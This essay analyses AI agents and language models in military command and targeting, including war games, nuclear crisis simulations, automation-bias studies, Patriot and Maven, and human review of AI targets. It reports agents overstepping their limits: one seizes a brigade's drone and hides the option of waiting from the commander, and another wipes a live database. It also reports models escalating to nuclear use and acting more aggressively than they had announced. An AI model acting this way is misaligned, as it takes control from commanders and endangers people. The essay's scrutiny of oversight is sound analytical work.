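Officers helped develop and stress-test the designs in three workshops, but language models did the scoring. The team gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same descriptions of the designs and of three Chinese campaigns that US forces might have to defend against. It repeated this until it had 90 scores for each design.

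| Design | Blockade | Missile and air strikes | Amphibious landing | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The adaptive design came first overall because the models predicted that its feedback loops would keep working as circumstances changed. Chinese doctrine aims to break an opponent's command networks, so the models rated highly a staff that could reorganise after an attack. The relational design won the landing scenario, where the defence has to carry out many actions in the right order and the models favoured having a person to coordinate them. Jensen nonetheless writes in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) that the adaptive model outperformed the alternatives "in each case".

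The adaptive design's overall score is also miscalculated. It is given as 4.39, but the design's three scenario scores average 4.23. The overall scores for the other two designs match their averages. The adaptive design still comes first, by a smaller margin.

A statistical test found that the differences between the designs' scores were larger than chance would explain. This is weak evidence of how real staffs would perform, because the models judged written descriptions. The description of the adaptive design emphasised adapting to change, and the scenarios emphasised an enemy who causes change, so that design was almost certain to score highly. The 90 scores also amount to far fewer than 90 independent opinions, because they came from three models that learned from much of the same text.

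The scores cover only the three new staff designs, so they can't support the study's claim that such staffs produce workable options faster than existing ones. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, and the Pentagon's AI office funded the research, according to CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*.

Rewriting doctrine around the adaptive staff based on these scores would be premature. The study is more useful as a source of ideas to test. It recommends several years of war games in which different staff designs face the same threats, which would answer its question. It also argues that human discretion matters most at the tense start of a blockade, and cites the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If that is right, doctrine should let commanders change how much the agents do as an operation develops.

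### A staff that trusted a bad plan

War games with real officers give a better idea of what people do with a machine's plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Scale AI's Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When the organisers later permitted it, the players immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

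Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team built on it and noticed the flaw only after about 30 minutes. Even then, one player defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The players caught the error, but only after the plan had shaped their thinking, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A check at the end of planning may find a mistake too late for the staff to start again. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they ask the machine, and to see the software fail in training before they rely on it. A brief delay evidently did not protect this team. Under a firmer procedure, the staff would list its own constraints, such as fuel and ammunition, and check the machine's plan against them as soon as it arrived.

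In another exercise, on 1 July, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They never considered Taiwan, and the software did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with a model from 2024 is far too little evidence for that, and the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise supports only the narrower conclusion that a subject may matter even if the software doesn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential".

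### Language models in simulated crises

The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. Researchers have studied this tendency toward aggression more systematically in simulated nuclear crises. These simulations differ greatly from assigning a drone, but they show how models choose between options when the stakes rise and time runs out.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, so it filled the role of leader 14 times.

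| Model | Seats in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Seats that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

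Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six seats (17 per cent) in games without a deadline and in all of its seats in games with one. These numbers are small, and Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The launcher agent set its own deadline of 03:10 and did not include waiting in its list of options. Payne's results strengthen the case for a rule that every such list must include waiting. Doctrine could also require an agent to show how it arrived at a deadline.

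Each turn, players announced an intention before acting. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Bluffing an opponent is legitimate in such a game and doesn't show that the model would mislead its own commander. But the change is a reason to doubt that an agent's good conduct in low-stakes work predicts how it will act when the stakes are high. A force that has come to trust an agent with supply requests should test it again before giving it targeting work.

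*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, found much lower rates with single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of them five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

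Part of the gap between the two studies is simple repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independent of the others, would use one in

1 − 0.981^16 ≈ 26 per cent

of games. That is still far below 64 to 86 per cent, so the rest must come from the models, the scenarios or the way each side's moves provoked the other. No human players took the same seats in Payne's games, so it is hard to know how much of the violence the game itself encouraged. All three models also have newer successors.

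The benchmark's most useful finding for a planning staff is that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Staff could ask a question several times during planning, as testers do, and doctrine could require them to report how the answers split.

Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate. But if a staff used a model to play the enemy in a war game, changing only the enemy's name might make it more dangerous.

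### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than the alternative. Aversion can be just as deadly as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the crew of an Aegis warship who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the system's correct reading.

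In the best-known survey experiment on the subject, published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Few of them would ever have to identify a real target. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

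In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with future officers. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed it. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error, which is trusting mistaken advice, and scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge, according to Defense One (2026).

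Halving the rate at which people follow bad advice halves the errors that get through, whatever the system's own error rate. An effect of that size would justify a lot of training. But the study compares two existing groups, and cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their lessons on AI, so Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training made the difference. The cadets were also volunteers rewarded with bonus marks, and their median completion time was 12 minutes. To test the training, an academy could give it to half a class and compare the two halves.

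*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest recent experiments, two studies in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike might do a lot of harm to civilians. Features that explained the machine's recommendation reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Schneier (2026) reproduces the main findings in *AI for Military Support*.

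One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), explains that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on a human intelligence officer than when relying on the software. The researcher also objects that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. That is a fair criticism of much of the debate, and the experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever the software proposes.

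Officers' willingness to approve a machine's proposals measures how much they trust it. It is weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes, because a suspicious officer may reject good and bad proposals alike. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposed strikes are wrong and a reviewer rejects half of all proposals at random. On average, five wrong strikes and 45 right ones go ahead, so there are fewer mistaken strikes, but they still make up 10 per cent of the strikes that take place. A force needs to know both how many errors its reviewers catch and how many sound proposals they reject.

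If people become warier as the harm to civilians grows, as the Israeli result suggests, they may be least careful in checking steps that seem to harm nobody, such as moving a drone. In the launcher example, that step left a brigade unwatched at a river crossing. Procedures that concentrate every safeguard on the final strike would add checks where officers are already careful. The results on explanation features suggest that displays should show the sources behind a recommendation. But if the explanation is wrong or incomplete, reducing people's distrust could do harm.

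Surveys of attitudes provide even less direct evidence of behaviour. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to find which of them affect trust. This can help designers choose features, but an officer who expresses sensible distrust on a questionnaire may still approve a proposal when tired.

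None of these experiments reproduces combat. Participants were not exhausted or under fire. They mostly judged a handful of cases, whereas a watch officer may face the fortieth proposal of the night after 39 good ones. They also knew that researchers were watching, which tends to make people more careful. Simulations have related weaknesses, since a real enemy would study the agent and feed it decoys, and the results of a real strike may stay unclear for weeks. Fear and fatigue could lead people to trust the machine or to ignore it, so combat would not necessarily make automation bias worse.

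### How much a human check removes

The result of the formula e(1 − d) depends heavily on how much time reviewers have. Suppose a full check of one proposal takes six minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a reviewer with less time checks as many proposals as possible and passes the rest unread. With three minutes per proposal, the reviewer can check half of them, so d falls to 40 per cent. With one minute, d falls to about 13 per cent. The next table gives the share of proposals that would still contain an error after review.

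| Time per proposal | Errors caught (d) | System wrong 30% of the time | System wrong 10% | System wrong 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 80% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 minutes | 40% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 minute | 13% | 26.0% | 8.7% | 2.6% |

The six minutes and the 80 per cent are assumptions, but the error rates are close to those from DASH. In the second experiment, a single reviewer checking 20 problems in an hour would have had three minutes for each, even if they looked only at the top option. With a tool that was right 70 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of the approved options would have been unworkable.

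A hurried reviewer may do better than this on gross errors, which are obvious at a glance. The subtle errors that Claude described would probably take most of the six minutes to find, so a quick look at every proposal might catch almost none of them. A force could measure how review time affects the share of errors caught by planting known errors in exercises and varying the time reviewers get.

Better software does not always reduce the number of errors that get past human reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cuts a tool's error rate from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, but reviewers relax so much that they catch 20 per cent of its errors instead of 80, the share of outputs with uncaught errors rises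 from 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent. So a force should measure again how many errors its reviewers catch after a major upgrade, even if the new software passes every test. Planting errors might also help keep reviewers alert, provided that someone removes any they miss.

The formula has a more basic limit, because it assumes that reviewers can see the error. A commentary in War on the Rocks separates ordinary automation bias, where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's favourite, from cases where the system has already narrowed the choice before the commander looks. If a share h of cases contains an error that never appears on the screen, the share that gets through becomes

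(e − h)(1 − d) + h.

Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they can see. If every error is visible, 2 per cent gets through, but if three of the ten percentage points are hidden, the figure rises to 4.4 per cent. Even a reviewer who caught every visible error would still let 3 per cent through. The road tunnel missing from the launcher agent's map was a hidden error, and so was the option of waiting, which never reached the commander.

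Adding a second reviewer helps only with visible errors. If two people each catch 80 per cent of them independently, together they miss 4 per cent. Two people who read the same summary will tend to miss the same things, so the second reviewer should start from the original reports. That person could also ask what the agent had ruled out, which reveals some of the hidden errors.

Doctrine could use these figures to set a minimum time for each kind of check and a maximum number of proposals per reviewer per hour, which would be more definite than requiring a human in the loop. It could also specify what to do when proposals arrive faster than that, such as adding reviewers, slowing the agent down, or letting the commander accept a higher error rate for a limited period and record the decision. The commander at the sawmill had less than seven minutes to examine at least five choices, which would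 have taken at least half an hour at six minutes each.

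## What happened when AI targeting systems went to war

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with software whose conclusions they have only seconds to check. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a Georgetown University study, compares the US Army's Patriot, a ground battery of radar and interceptor missiles, with the Navy's Aegis, which does much the same job on warships. The two systems have similar automation, but the Army and Navy wrote different doctrine for them.

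### Patriot and Aegis

Both systems can work at four levels of automation.

| Who does what | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| The crew labels each radar contact as friendly, unknown or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The software labels contacts | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine |
| The software picks out threats and the crew decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
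| The software fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

In the Aegis column, "doctrine" means rules that a crew switches on in the ship's computers. One such rule might label a contact by its speed, course and position.

The Army and the Navy preferred different levels of automation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Army training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy had several trained sailors work on identifying each contact, even when the software could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be faulty.

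During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those losses a battery locked on to a US F-16, as SpaceNews reports, and the aircraft attacked the battery in the belief that it was an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated and found three main shortfalls:

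- The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises.
- Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

The battery that hit the Tornado was especially isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

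In 30 days the Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. When nearly everything on the radar is friendly, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the launches.

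The Army had written and taught its doctrine well before the war, but had designed it for a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby. A force that writes doctrine for AI agents before it has seen them in use could easily make the same kind of mistake.

Human approval did not reliably prevent the errors either. CSET found that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft. The F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Crews who have spent years learning to trust the software will probably keep trusting it for a while, even if headquarters changes a firing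 rule overnight.

The Board examined the incidents and named the operating philosophy as one of the causes, so doctrine and training very likely contributed to the losses. It is much harder to show that the Navy's approach is safer. Under that approach, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* recounts that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down. That ship, the cruiser Gettysburg, also carries Aegis.

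There are also too few accidents on either side to compare rates, and Patriot operated in an unusually crowded sky in 2003. Navy crews following their own doctrine might also have shot down the Tornado because of a faulty friend-or-foe signal. Under the same 1991 manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly.

The Board recommended more operator control, which meant changing the software, displays and training as well as the written procedures. It did not suggest withdrawing Patriot in the meantime, because the Army would depend on it for years.

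### How Maven turns a detection into a strike order

Patriot's software makes decisions about objects already in the sky, while the Maven Smart System covers much more of the targeting process, from the first detection to the result of the strike. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more imagery than analysts could review. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites collected in a single day.

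CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of the process:

1. The system gathers data from many sensors and reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software finds a possible target, such as a vehicle, and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen.
3. An analyst reviews the label.
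4. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces for the strike, using criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result through the sensor feeds.

Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no measurement of rigour. Some of the old delay was waste, but some gave another person a chance to recheck the target.

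Language models are a newer part of Maven. They answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. An anonymous official at the US satellite intelligence agency, quoted in a recent book on Maven, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

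After the dispute over Anthropic's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it inside Maven. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work. A new model would also need new tests.

Maven has tools for building agents, but in the public demonstrations a person still starts each main step. Its record in war is therefore indirect evidence about agents that choose their own steps, like the one in the launcher example.

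The US military was using Maven widely long before it revised its doctrine to match. The XVIII Airborne Corps tried the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024, but a year later army doctrine still did not reflect the results. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the first strikes of the war with Iran, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon reportedly approved its revised targeting doctrine in April. In June, Paul Lushenko, who had earlier surveyed officers about AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that it was imperative to have guidelines on how staffs use such tools and who answers for misuse.

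The Pentagon fielded Maven despite the gap, but the gap may have slowed learning. According to CSIS, Congress's audit office reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, and that awareness of lessons from experiments was limited.

### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven existed.

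The main official account is from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, said that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. Maven's users had quadrupled to more than 50,000. He said the question was no longer whether such systems worked but how to extend them to three million people.

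The statement is good evidence of scale but weaker evidence that the system worked well, because it omits how many of the 13,000 targets the AI had found, how often staff rejected a proposal and how many strikes hit the wrong thing. Stanley's office also runs Maven and was asking Congress to support it.

Stanley said that the systems had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". For example, a cut from two days to 30 seconds would be a 5,760-fold gain, while a cut from two weeks to four hours would be an 84-fold gain.

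Both statements could be true if they describe different work. Maven might take seconds to match one detected target with an available aircraft, while several staffs might take hours to agree on a day's strikes. Stanley did not define either period. Which period includes the review of the target matters a great deal for human oversight, because a few hours may leave room for a proper check but a few seconds do not.

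### How much reviewing 13,000 targets would take

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the work involved. The number of reviewer-hours needed each day is

targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 60.

Stanley did not say how many days US forces carried out strikes. The period from 28 February to the testimony was 76 days, so the average was at least 171 targets a day. If the strikes took place over about 40 days, which fits "weeks" better, the average was 325. The table uses the six minutes per check assumed for the sawmill and the half hour that five such checks would take. These times are illustrations, and nobody has published the real ones.

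| Pace of strikes | Reviewer-hours a day at 6 minutes | Reviewer-hours a day at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 171 targets a day (76 days) | 17 | 86 |
| 325 targets a day (40 days) | 33 | 163 |
| 1,000 targets (first day) | 100 | 500 |

A big headquarters could supply enough staff for even the largest figure, which would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. So the number of targets does not by itself show that staff approved them unread.

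But the 63 would have to be qualified, and Maven's main selling point is that it needs fewer people. A force cannot cut officers and also rely on them to review targets. A targeting cell of 20, the size the XVIII Airborne Corps managed with, would have had about 14 minutes for each of the first day's targets if all 20 had done nothing but review for 12 hours.

Staff could also have done much of the work before the war. They normally prepare opening-day targets in advance, perhaps by months, when there is time to check them carefully. But a target that was correct when checked may have changed by the time a missile arrives.

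### The school at Minab

Early on 28 February, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to NBC News in *Democrats ask Pentagon about Iran school strike and role of AI* (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said he didn't know enough about it.

The New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible for the strike on the school. According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, the strike resulted from a targeting mistake. US forces were attacking an Iranian base next to the school, and the school building had once been part of that base.

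Much less is public about AI's role. The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools in the war, and Maven supported the targeting on that first day. According to Air Force Times, unnamed former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", pointing to out-of-date data that people had prepared and fed into Maven. Their account is not a published finding, but if it is right, the faulty record was already wrong when it entered Maven.

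The idea that an AI system picked out the school by itself remains an allegation. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the strike looked like a human targeting failure in which the missile flew to the coordinates it was given. He had no inside knowledge of the strike.

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 12 March to ask whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Such questions can be hard to answer afterwards. When critics asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting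 out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

Even when people rather than AI are to blame for an outdated target record, AI can increase the number of mistaken strikes by letting a force hit more targets. Suppose that one target record in a thousand is dangerously out of date. A force that strikes 1,300 targets in a campaign will hit about one wrong building, and a force that strikes 13,000 will hit about 13, even though the records are no worse. A faster system therefore needs better records, or better checks on them, to keep the number of mistakes the same.

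Under joint doctrine, staff were already supposed to build a folder on each target, check the target against the law and confirm before the attack that it was still valid, so missing doctrine on AI is not an obvious cause of the strike. If the preliminary finding is correct, one of those steps failed or nobody carried it out properly. The doctrine may have lacked a limit on the age of target data, which ordinary software could enforce by blocking an old record until someone had looked at a new image.

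A Pentagon centre for civilian protection would be a natural place to write such a rule. Congress required the Pentagon to set up the centre to develop training and doctrine, but the Trump administration has sought to close it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

A House bill of July 2026 from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would instead require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help against the launcher agent's errors at the sawmill. It might not have helped at Minab, because on the former officials' account the faulty data came from people. A commander could have satisfied the rule by consulting the same old record. Requiring the second source to be recent and independent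 would be more useful than requiring that it not be AI.

### The September hearing on human approval

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The argument had spread beyond philosophers and lawyers, and it now concerned an actual war.

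The witnesses at the hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a Ukrainian governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. No Pentagon official was listed, so the two sides did not respond to each other's arguments there.

The administration has responded to this concern by saying that people make the decisions. According to Good Morning America (2026), Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions. The Pentagon said in June that its new agents keep commanders "in charge of every decision". These statements address the fear that machines will fire by themselves, but not the witnesses' point that a person can approve every strike and still have little control. The Pentagon could address that point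 by publishing how long reviews take, how often reviewers reject a target and how many planted errors they catch in exercises.

NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that senior members of the defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, which made it harder for Congress to ask for such figures. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was still confident that a human was in the loop for strikes.

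The war prompted lawmakers to propose new rules. Bryan Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes on Iran, and that the House committee now wanted some governance around them. He pointed out that a conventional planning staff includes many kinds of experts who check each other. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. His concern is reasonable, and an expiry date on each restriction would partly address it.

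### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, while lawmakers were still debating how to govern the tools it had used in Iran. The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents will give commanders options within seconds. Stanley's office leads the programme with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The announcement names two suppliers: Palantir, the company behind Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents.

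Perez reports in the trade outlet MeriTalk that the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Pentagon wants to offer agents through a common network so that units do not have to build their own. This should help with oversight, because testers could examine a single set of agents and logs.

According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Someone could have described the launcher agent the same way, even though it picked out the vehicle and dropped the option of waiting. A more informative promise would cover what happens before the decision, including whether the agents may redirect sensors and whether commanders can see the options the agents discard.

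Some critics doubt that the agents can do the job at all. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it must make things up when a task requires more computation. The argument is sound for a model that answers in one go, but it applies much less to an agent that passes its calculations to ordinary software, as the launcher agent could when it needed a damage estimate.

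The worries about governance are more persuasive. A defence intelligence official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents, and that tracking how each one performed was a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, described a company whose agent had wiped a live database. Pashkov said the danger was a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

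According to Stanley's testimony, users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May. The service had 1.2 million users and had trained about 30,000 people, or one user in 40. Most of these agents presumably do office work, where mistakes are less serious than in targeting. But some give guidance on the law of armed conflict, and Stanley said that such agents were "replacing static manuals". Unlike a manual, an agent may give two officers different answers to the same question. If agents become the usual way to look up doctrine, someone will have to test how accurately they repeat it.

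New doctrine may have preceded Agent Network. The Pentagon reportedly approved its revised targeting doctrine two months before the launch, but the text is unpublished and may not cover agents of this kind. Testing is due to continue "throughout development and fielding", so some units could receive the agents before testers have finished. If any doctrine was missing, its absence caused no visible delay, since the Pentagon announced the launch within the six months that the January strategy allowed for a first demonstration.

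Little public information has followed. A later description from the Potomac Officers Club, a forum for military contractors, largely repeats the June announcement. No test results appear to have been published, nor any figures on how many headquarters use the agents or how often commanders reject their options. "Launched" may therefore mean anything from a pilot in a few offices to daily use in three commands.

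### Army Cyber Command's governance board

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, has described a more cautious way of giving agents authority. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, explained it at an Army conference in Washington on 12 October.

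The command gives every agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role. People watch the agent do routine tasks. A governance board then decides, task by task, whether the agent may work unsupervised or still needs a human. Eubank said the command was learning where to draw that line "daily and weekly". All the work still had a human in the loop, and the teams of agents checked in with the human team every day.

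Here the rules develop during fielding, and agents get more freedom only after the board agrees. The method resembles Nichols's proposal to qualify agents for particular tasks on real missions, except that a board decides, not the commander who wants the work done. It also produces a record of who approved each permission, which investigators would have needed after the launcher agent took the brigade's drone.

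The command is deliberately moving more slowly because the rules are not settled. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Waiting for the board to approve a task reduces the time saved, but probably only modestly, as long as a person can check the result much faster than they could produce it.

The method is less certain to work for targeting. An agent repeats routine network tasks often, so the board can see hundreds of results before it decides. A headquarters might hunt a missile launcher only a few times in a war, and it may never learn whether the vehicle at the sawmill was the right one. Neither the board's criteria nor the agents' error rates are public. A targeting staff that copied the method would have to get most of its evidence from exercises, and might reasonably let an agent search archives on its own long before it let one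 move a drone.
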